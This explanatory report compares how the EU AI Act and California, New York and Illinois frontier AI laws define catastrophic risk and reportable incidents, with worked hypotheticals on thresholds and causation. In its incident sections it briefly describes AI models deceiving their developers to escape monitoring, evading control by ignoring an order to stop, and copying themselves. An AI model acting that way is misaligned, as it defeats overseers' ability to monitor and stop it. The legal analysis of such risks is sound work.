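# Narrow and Broad Legal Definitions of AI Harm and Their Effects on Enforcement and Compliance

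## What a legal definition of AI harm does

A legal definition of AI harm is the part of a statute that specifies which bad outcomes of artificial intelligence the statute covers. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have adopted such definitions for the most capable AI models. The American definitions cover only mass casualties or property losses above a billion dollars, and only when these happen in certain listed ways. The European definition also covers damage to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A definition's breadth, meaning how many events it covers, affects what companies test for before they release a model, what they report when something goes wrong, and what cases an enforcer can bring to court.

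The American statutes cover "frontier models", which Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes as large, general-purpose systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model qualifies once its training, including later fine-tuning, has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Few companies can pay for that much computing power. Brookings estimates that California's law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The EU AI Act starts from a larger class, "general-purpose AI models". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* summarizes these as models that show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many downstream systems. The Act's safety duties apply only to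 those that carry "systemic risk".

The definition of harm is so important in AI law because a single model has many different uses. A law on car brakes can leave harm undefined, because everyone knows what happens when brakes fail. But the same AI model writes poems, repairs software and answers questions about viruses, so simply ordering its developer to "prevent harm" would give very little guidance. The developer would not know whether harm includes a libellous sentence, a lost job or a stolen password. Until the law defines harm, a company cannot know what to assess, and an enforcer cannot show that the company failed to assess it.

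One definition can also affect several provisions of a statute. In California's current law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), the term "catastrophic risk" determines what a company's published safety plan must cover, which internal assessments go to the state, which misleading statements are unlawful, which employee disclosures are legally protected and which city ordinances the state law displaces. Widening or narrowing the definition changes all of these.

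### The main laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025. Houthoff's *AI Act* notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

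In August 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and would have let the state's Attorney General sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents as its milder successor. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document saying which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches them.

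New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. Illinois was third, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that it was signed on 6 July 2026 and that it adds a new requirement for a yearly outside audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin only in 2028.

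| Law | Takes effect | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Wilson Sonsini |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York State Senate |
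| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (text as the state Senate passed it) | Illinois General Assembly |

The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. Its two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The American penalties are small by comparison, and the clauses that set them cover only "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

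### The pieces of a definition

An invented clause, simpler than any real one, shows the working parts:

> "Severe harm" means a foreseeable risk that a covered model will directly cause the deaths of more than 100 people through a cyberattack, except an attack that relies on publicly available information.

A criminal gang might use a developer's model to help write software that disables hospital computers, and 60 patients might die as a result. The clause would not cover this, because 60 deaths fall short of its threshold of 100. If the threshold were 50, the clause would probably still not cover it, because the gang, more than the model, directly caused the deaths. If the clause also said "materially contribute to" instead of "directly cause", it would cover the event, unless the model only repeated what anyone could read in an online manual, in which case the exception would exclude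 it. An event must meet every condition, so loosening one has no effect if another still excludes the event.

The size threshold is the most visible condition, but its effect depends on more than the number. Changing "deaths" to "deaths or serious injuries" would widen the invented clause without changing the figure of 100. So would adding up a company's harms over time. California's law counts only losses "arising from a single incident", so ten thousand unrelated frauds of $200,000 each, two billion dollars in all, would not reach its billion-dollar threshold. Under a separate provision, a fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property.

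The listed causes also affect how broad a definition is. Adding biological weapons to "cyberattack" would widen the invented clause, and deleting the list would widen it far more, to include, for instance, bad medical advice that killed a hundred people. SB 1047 took a middle course by listing causes and adding a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. A listed cause can have its own conditions. California's current law counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. This would probably rule out the attack on the hospitals, whatever the death toll, because the gang was in charge.

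The causal clause sets how much the model must have contributed to the harm. This matters greatly for misuse, where a person's actions always come between the model's output and the harm to the victim. A definition that requires the model to "directly cause" harm excludes most misuse cases, while one that requires it to "materially contribute" covers many of them but leaves room for dispute over how much help is material.

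Wording about likelihood is harder to rank from narrow to broad. Changing "foreseeable" to California's phrase, "foreseeable and material", narrows the clause by excluding remote or trivial chances. "Unreasonable", the word in SB 1047, changes the kind of judgment required, because whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on the burden of preventing it. A tiny chance of an enormous disaster might seem too remote to be material, yet still be unreasonable to take if an easy precaution would remove it.

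An exclusion removes harms that the rest of the definition would cover, so a broad exclusion narrows the definition. The invented exclusion removes any attack that "relies on" public information, and most attacks do to some extent. California's exclusion is narrower, covering information that a model outputs only if the public can already get it in "substantially similar form" from a source other than such a model. If a model assembled scattered public facts into a usable plan, the invented exclusion might therefore apply when California's would not.

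Often, therefore, neither of two definitions is simply broader than the other. A clause covering ten deaths from cyberattacks and a clause covering a thousand deaths from any cause each cover events the other omits. "Broad" and "narrow" are useful for describing the difference between the European and American laws, but a claim about the effects of breadth ought to name the part of the definition that produces them.

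Which companies and models a law covers is a separate question from how it defines harm, although debate often confuses the two. In the invented clause, coverage depends on the word "covered", which a legislature could redefine without changing the definition of harm. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to coverage. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, and he argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". The first RAISE text used a different test, more than $100 million spent on computing for training, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Tests based on spending and revenue can cover different companies even when the definition of harm is the same.

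### Risks to look for, incidents to report

Definitions of harm serve two purposes, and the laws mostly use a separate term for each. Companies use a risk definition before anything has happened, to decide which abilities to test for and which safeguards to build. The three states use the term "catastrophic risk" for this, and the EU Act uses "systemic risk". An incident definition applies afterwards and determines when a company must inform the authorities. The American term is "critical safety incident", and the European term is "serious incident".

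The state laws define four kinds of incident, only one of which is a risk that has come true. Two others require only a single death or bodily injury, resulting from either the theft of a model or loss of control over it. The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The threshold for reporting is therefore much lower in some respects than the threshold for planning.

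If a risk definition is too narrow, companies may never look for a danger, while an incident definition that is too narrow keeps the authorities from hearing about dangers that have already appeared. Near misses are the most likely to go unreported. SB 1047 would have made the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. California dropped this approach. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended SB 53 to narrow certain incident categories to those that actually result in harm.

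Laws that define an incident also set a deadline for reporting it. California allows 15 days from discovery. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that New York and Illinois both allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. All three states require disclosure within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A company with 72 hours to report has much less time than one with 15 days to argue about whether its model "materially contributed".

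### The duties attached

How much the wording of a definition matters depends on its legal consequences. The lightest duty is to publish. If a company must describe how it handles catastrophic risk and is unsure whether some danger qualifies, it can add a page. A duty to follow the published plan is heavier because the company is then bound by what it added, and all three state laws penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. A reporting duty requires the company to decide whether each event qualifies, often with poor information. A ban on release is much heavier, since an ambiguous word can hold back a product on which a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Liability for the harm itself may be the heaviest consequence. SB 1047 moved in that direction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024),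 the Attorney General could have held developers liable under the bill if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

New York changed its law's duties and its definition of harm at the same time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* compares the two versions. The bill of June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its definition required the developer's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm to be a probable consequence of that conduct. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that the threshold was 100 people dead or seriously injured. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul complained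 that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments removed the ban, cut the penalties to a tenth and adopted California's definition, which has a looser causal requirement and a threshold of more than 50 people. Because the definition became wider in those two respects while the duties became lighter, comparing the definitions alone would wrongly suggest that New York had toughened its law.

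### Four ways to judge a definition

The first outcome that matters is clarity of duty, meaning whether people inside a company can tell in advance what the law requires of them. A clear duty does not guarantee good testing. A company may know its duty exactly and test thoroughly for the dangers on a short list, yet miss the one that eventually causes damage because it was not listed. A longer list might correct this, or it might spread the same staff over more tests and make each one worse.

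Volume of litigation, including government investigations, is the easiest outcome to count but probably the hardest to interpret. A lack of cases may mean that companies understand and obey the law, or that the law is so narrow that it covers hardly anything. The number of cases may also have little to do with the definition. The New York and Illinois laws create no right for private persons to sue, and California leaves its penalties to the Attorney General, so a single office in each state decides how many penalty cases to bring.

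Room for evasion means how easily a company can keep doing what the law was aimed at while staying outside its wording. Vague wording leaves room because a company can interpret a term like "material" in its own favour. Exact wording also leaves room, because companies can see from a number exactly where the limit is. Brookings reports a concern that companies might avoid coverage by training models to just below 10^26 operations or arranging their affairs to keep revenue under $500 million.

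## The definitions in American frontier AI laws

Five American texts define severe harm from frontier models, but they contain only three different definitions. The first is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed. The second is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as legislators passed it in June 2025. The third is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* amended the RAISE Act to use the SB 53 definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, adopted the same wording. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, calls the California and New York definitions identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier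 AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to both.

The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act seems to have been in force for about a week. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the original bill in return for a promise that legislators would pass the agreed changes separately. The bill was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Gluck dates the signing to 19 December 2025, which puts the effective date in about the third week of March 2026. Hochul signed the changes on 27 March.

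| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million in damage (not for weapons) | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
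| Listed causes | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model under limited human oversight | The same kinds of weapon; serious crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and four named crimes by a model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision; evading control |
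| Catch-all | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None |
| Causal clause | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled", plus three conditions if a person inflicts the harm | "Materially contribute" |
| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk", in the duties | "Unreasonable risk", in the duties | "Foreseeable and material risk", in the definition |
| Exclusions | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm from other software; harm unconnected to the developer's own acts | None | Information public in substantially similar form; lawful federal activity; harm from other software |

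### People and money

SB 1047's dollar threshold is half that of the later texts, and the texts also differ in which damage counts toward it. SB 1047 counted "damage" without limiting it to property, and it included the combined damage from a "series of cyberattacks." Five linked attacks that each caused $100 million in damage could have met its threshold. SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property from a single incident.

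The June 2025 RAISE text had no single-incident rule and no clause on share prices. If a model acting alone had committed a fraud that cut a company's market value by $2 billion, shareholders could have argued that this damaged their "rights in money or property". The amended act rules out that argument because New York also copied California's separate clause that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage.

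SB 1047 does not define "mass casualties". A developer could not have told from the bill whether 30 injured people were enough, or whether the injuries had to be serious. Casualties were also the only measure of harm in the weapons clause. If a radioactive release had made a city centre unusable at a cost of $3 billion but hurt almost no one, it would have fallen outside that clause, and the state would have had to rely on the catch-all. SB 53 applies its property threshold to every listed cause, so the later definition is wider on this point.

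SB 1047's dollar thresholds would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, but SB 53's $1 billion threshold is fixed. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion in twenty years will buy what about $550 million buys now, so the definition of "catastrophic risk" will slowly widen without any vote. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend updates, but the requirement doesn't cover "catastrophic risk".

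### Listed causes

All three definitions include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only SB 53 requires the model to provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon. Gluck calls this a relatively high standard. A model that taught a novice undergraduate chemistry might contribute to an attack without giving expert-level help. Under SB 1047 and the June 2025 text, the level of help did not matter in itself, as long as the model materially enabled the harm.

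The lists of crimes differ more. SB 1047 and the June 2025 text covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as soliciting or aiding such a crime. SB 53 lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, plus cyberattacks. Suppose a model running a chemical plant on its own releases toxic gas through something like gross negligence and kills 120 people. Both earlier definitions would probably have covered this. SB 53 does not list involuntary manslaughter, so it probably would not cover the deaths unless the model had also evaded someone's control.

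All three definitions count criminal conduct only if the model acts more or less alone, but they set different limits on human involvement. SB 1047 covered conduct with "limited" human oversight, intervention or supervision, which could include a case where an operator checks a screen twice a day. The June 2025 text required that the model act with no meaningful human intervention. SB 53 requires that there be no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision. Adding oversight and supervision narrows the definition, since any one of the three excludes an event. If an operator watches closely while a model steals from bank accounts and never intervenes, the June 2025 wording arguably covers the theft, while SB 53's does not.

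SB 1047 had a separate clause for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which covered both attacks that a model conducted and attacks for which it gave a person "precise instructions." The June 2025 text dropped this clause, so cyberattacks counted only as crimes that a model committed by itself. SB 53 lists cyberattacks again, on any target, but still only those without meaningful human oversight, and it does not restore the language on precise instructions. For attacks that people carry out with a model's help, which are the ordinary kind of misuse, that omission matters more than the increase in the damage threshold from $500 million to $1 billion.

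SB 53 also added a cause that neither earlier definition listed, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The evasion need not involve a crime. For example, an event qualifies if a model ignores an order to stop and the resulting blackout causes more than a billion dollars in property damage.

SB 1047's catch-all had no numerical threshold or list of causes, and it did not require the model to act alone. If a model had materially enabled a person to sabotage a dam and drown hundreds of people, the harm would probably have qualified. The later texts exclude any event from an unlisted cause, regardless of how many people it kills.

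### How much the model must contribute

The two earlier definitions use "materially enabled", which suggests that the model made the harm possible or at least much easier. SB 53 uses "materially contribute", which seems to require only that the model played a significant part in the harm. On that reading, SB 53 has the looser causal clause, though no court has yet interpreted either phrase in these laws.

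Under the June 2025 text, harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable, probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The requirement of a probable consequence would have been very hard to satisfy. Releasing a capable model to millions of people may make it likely that someone will attempt a crime with it, but hardly ever makes a particular mass killing probable. The 2026 amendments removed this language but kept a clause allowing a large developer to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

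The texts also differ in where they address likelihood. SB 1047 and the June 2025 text defined only the harm and put the words "unreasonable risk" in the duties. SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A model could meet that test even if the harm was very unlikely. SB 53 includes likelihood in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a danger must be both foreseeable and material to qualify, and a developer's published framework need not discuss dangers that do not.

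### What the exclusions remove

The June 2025 text did not exclude public information, so it was broader than the other two in this one respect. A developer could still have argued that repeating a textbook did not "materially enable" anything.

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". A reply to the LessWrong essay *My takes on SB 1047* pointed out that this exclusion was narrower than the essay and many other people had assumed. A developer could still be liable for repeating public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably have found, such as a method found only in specialist journals.

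SB 53 changed that exclusion in three ways. It dropped the reference to the ordinary person, so the obscure journal article now counts as public, which narrows the definition of harm. The other two changes widen it. The information must now be publicly available in a "substantially similar form", and it must be available from a source other than a foundation model of any size. SB 1047 ruled out only models large enough for the bill to cover. Under SB 53, a developer therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's small chatbot gives the same answer.

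SB 53's two remaining exclusions probably matter less. One covers lawful activity of the federal government, including military use. The other covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion appears to add nothing.

### What developers must report

The California, New York and Illinois laws now list the same four categories of critical safety incidents.

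| Incident | Must someone already have died or suffered injury? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or takes a model's weights without authorisation | Yes, at least one death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Not necessarily; property losses above $1 billion are enough |
| A developer or user loses control of a model | Yes, at least one death or bodily injury |
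| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

The deception category applies only if the model deceives its developer, not just a customer or an outside company. The episode must also show increased catastrophic risk, so the full definition of that term applies, including its thresholds, causes and exclusions. If thieves copy a model's weights and have not yet hurt anyone, the developer has nothing to report. The developer also has nothing to report if a model escapes its operators' control and does $900 million of damage without injuring anyone or deceiving the developer. The 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face made this gap a practical question.

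No incident category in the two earlier texts required an injury, apart from the June 2025 text's separate mention of known critical harms. Both listed a model acting by itself other than at a user's request, the theft or escape of weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. SB 1047 added unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm, and the June 2025 text added unauthorised use of any kind. A listed event also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm under SB 1047, or provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increase under the June 2025 text.

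California's SB 53 has a second, slightly wider definition of an incident in its whistleblower provisions. This definition includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage, even without injury, and covers all foundation models, with no minimum computing power. It only helps determine which employees are protected, namely those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents, and does not require developers to report anything more.

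Summaries can easily miss small changes like these. Gluck's table adds "loss of property" to the loss-of-control category, which the enacted text limits to death or bodily injury. It also attributes the phrase "demonstrable evidence" to the amended RAISE Act, but the phrase comes from the June 2025 version. A compliance officer relying on the table would report some events unnecessarily and might hesitate over some that the law requires them to report.

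### One attack under every text

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model, through an ordinary paid account, to attack several California hospitals and part of the state's power supply. The model gives precise instructions for the break-in and helps write the malicious software, while gang members direct the attack from start to finish. The attack causes $700 million in damage, all of it to property, and seriously injures 30 people, none of whom die.

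SB 1047's definition covers this attack. Hospitals and power lines are critical infrastructure because disabling them would have a debilitating effect on public health and safety in the state. The model provided precise instructions, and the damage exceeds $500 million. That dollar threshold is enough, so it does not matter whether 30 injuries are "mass casualties". The answer might change if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same instructions without such a model, because the exclusion would then apply. It could also change if the model gave only general advice. The cyberattack clause would then not apply, and the Attorney General would have to rely on the catch-all. The developer would reply that legislators chose the words "precise instructions" on purpose, and that a catch-all should not override that choice.

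The attack does not meet the definition in the June 2025 RAISE text. Its 30 victims and $700 million in damage fall below the thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. It also does not meet the causal requirement, because no one built a weapon and the model acted with meaningful human intervention, since people directed the attack.

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 exclude the attack for the same two reasons. First, it harmed 30 people and caused $700 million in damage, and the laws require more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Second, the gang directed the attack. Either reason is enough on its own, as changing the facts one at a time shows.

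| Version of the attack | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People direct it; $700 million; 30 injured | Covered | Not covered: size and cause | Not covered: size and cause |
| People direct it; $1.4 billion; 30 injured | Covered | Not covered: cause | Not covered: cause |
| The model acts alone; $700 million; 30 injured | Covered | Not covered: size | Not covered: size |
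| The model acts alone; $1.4 billion; 30 injured | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |

Cutting SB 53's threshold to $500 million would therefore not be enough for the definition to cover the original attack. A legislature would also have to restore something like SB 1047's clause on instructions. The last row is marked "probably" because of the rule on intervening human actors. Even if the gang started the model and then left it alone, a developer could argue that the gang had inflicted the harm.

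These answers concern an attack that has already happened, but a catastrophic risk is assessed in advance. A developer that foresaw a real chance of its model disabling a whole region's power supply by itself would have to plan for that, even if the first such attack turned out to cost only $700 million.

Under the reporting duty, by contrast, the 30 injuries are more than enough, but the attack is not the right kind of event. The gang had an ordinary account, so no one stole the weights. The model did as its users asked, so no one lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer. Under the three current laws, the developer would have no duty to report the attack, even though it put 30 people in hospital. If the gang had stolen the weights first, a single injury would have made the attack reportable.

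SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours because criminals had used the model without authorisation to enable critical harm. The June 2025 text might also have required one. The attack was too small to be a critical harm under that text, but unauthorised use counted if it gave evidence of a greater risk. The developer could have argued that a human-directed attack is poor evidence of what a model would do alone.

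### Terms to count and terms to judge

Before a release, a developer can only guess whether its model could contribute to 40 deaths or 60, so in practice the thresholds in these definitions indicate the rough scale of disaster to plan for. They can be applied exactly only after an incident, when the deaths can be counted and someone has to decide whether to report the incident or bring a case.

Even the countable terms are partly vague. SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not "serious injury". Its definition of "property" includes intangible property, but the act does not explain how to value a loss. Much of the $700 million in the example might realistically be cancelled operations, lost revenue and the wages of people repairing computers, and it is debatable whether those are damage to property. The phrase in the June 2025 text, "rights in money or property", would have covered them more easily.

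Other terms, most importantly "materially contribute", require judgment however good the evidence is. If the gang wrote most of its software and the model only fixed an error that had stopped it from running, the model did very little of the work, but the attack would have failed without it. SB 53 does not settle whether "materially" refers to the size of the contribution or to the difference it made.

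"Meaningful human oversight" is similarly hard to define. A gang member who approves each of a model's steps without reading them is present but isn't supervising the model. If this approval counts as meaningful oversight, a developer or attacker can take almost any attack outside the definition by adding an approval button. If it doesn't count, someone must decide how much attention is enough.

"Evading the control" of a developer or user could be read narrowly or very broadly. When a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, the developer loses some control over it and the user gains some. If this counted as evasion, much human-directed misuse would fall within SB 53's definition after all, perhaps including the $1.4 billion version of the hospital attack. The more natural reading is that the model itself must do the evading, since the clause appears in a list of things a model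 does, but the act does not define control.

The three states leave different bodies to settle such questions, so identical words may come to mean different things. California instructs courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and gives no agency general power to make rules under it. New York's new office can adopt regulations to implement the state's act and can consider further reporting requirements. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency issues guidance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. For instance, New York could adopt a rule that approving steps without reading them is not meaningful oversight, while a California court could decide that it is.

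For now the covered companies face one American definition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds the tests for which models and developers are covered "materially identical" in all three states, so a developer covered by the California or New York law will almost certainly be covered by the Illinois one if it operates there. The definition's wording excludes the hospital attack, but it doesn't show whether companies test for such attacks anyway. Gluck observes that neither the California nor the New York law requires any particular test, so two developers under the same definition could do very different amounts of testing. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.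 Whether he is right depends on what companies do after publishing their plans. The American laws don't allow a comparison of how narrow and broad definitions work in practice, because SB 1047 never took effect and New York's first definition lasted about a week.

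## The definitions in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act's broad definition of AI harm is in force, and developers must comply with it. The European Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice narrow that definition, so what a company must do depends on all three texts.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems and added two bans. They did not change the definitions of systemic risk and serious incident or the duties that depend on them.

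### Systemic risk

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they damage, or could foreseeably damage, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
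- It can spread at scale across the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model and sell the results.

The EU definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of money, and it doesn't list causes. Suppose thousands of banks use the same model to help decide on loans, and it rates applicants from one ethnic minority slightly too low. This could not be a catastrophic risk under California's definition, because the model kills no one and destroys no property. But it is a negative effect on fundamental rights that spreads through many businesses, so it meets much of the EU definition. It is harder to say whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which the EU definition also requires.

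Many small frauds could count together under the European definition because it has no single-incident rule like SB 53's. Spread at scale is also one of the definition's conditions.

The Act has no exclusion for publicly available information, but its requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities has some of the same effect. If a criminal could get the same help from an older model or a library book, the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced models.

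Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives examples of systemic risks from general-purpose AI models, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also mentions weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. Recitals explain a European law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties themselves. Developers can learn from the list that both bioweapons and bias may matter, but not how serious either must be.

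Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model, track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. California lets a developer decide in its own framework how to handle a catastrophic risk, whereas the European duty to mitigate applies whatever the company's plan contains, so a broad definition can cost a developer more.

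### Serious incidents

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the outcomes in Article 3 of the Act. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the outcome. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the deadlines.

| Outcome | Wording in the Act | Deadline under the code |
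|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | "Serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation | 2 days |
| Cybersecurity | Not in the Act's definition | 5 days, for a serious breach |
| Death | Death of a person | 10 days |
| Health | Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Fundamental rights | Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect them | 15 days |
| Property or environment | Serious harm | 15 days |

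Article 3 of the Act does not mention a serious cybersecurity breach, although CSIS presents one as part of the Act's definition. A company that has not signed the code would therefore have no clear duty under the Act to report a theft if thieves copied its model's weights but had not yet harmed anyone.

The wording on fundamental rights is the widest because it has no qualifier such as "serious". Read literally, it covers a chatbot that reveals one customer's personal data in breach of data protection law. The wording on infrastructure is stricter than it looks. Engineers can usually restore a power supply, so a three-day blackout is arguably not "irreversible".

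The European causal clause is looser than the American one, since a model can indirectly lead to a harm without contributing much to it. An attack like the one on the hospitals and power supply would probably be a serious incident in Europe, because the model indirectly led to serious injuries. Signatories of the code would also have had to assess the risk of such attacks beforehand. If a model escaped its operators' control and did $900 million of damage without injuring anyone, that would count as a serious incident too, though American law would not require a report.

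The definition concerns AI systems, but Article 55 places the reporting duty on providers of models. A model is the trained component, and a system is a product that uses it, such as a customer service chatbot. When another company runs the chatbot, the model's provider may never learn what went wrong. The code notes that the relevant information is often scattered and may disappear before the provider hears of an incident, so signatories agree to keep records in advance. They must also consider near misses when they identify risks, although a near miss is not itself a serious incident.

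### Harm in the Act's bans

Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI, and some of these bans include their own harm test. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group. The ban applies only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to someone. Harm to one person is enough, regardless of how advanced the system is. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant" here either. A company would have to judge for itself whether the ban covers, say, a sales chatbot that talks a confused pensioner into a €3,000 contract.

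The two bans added in 2026, which have applied since 2 December, do not require proof of harm. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council treated such material as harmful in itself, so enforcers do not have to show that a particular victim suffered. The wording of the ban on intimate images still limits its scope, because the person must be identifiable and the depiction realistic, which excludes cartoons.

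Applying the ban still requires judgment when a company sells a system that it did not intend for this purpose. The ban covers such a system only if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Disputes are therefore likely to be about the quality of a company's filters rather than the amount of harm.

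### Which models count

The duties on systemic risk apply to few models. The Commission's guidelines, as Steptoe summarizes them, treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

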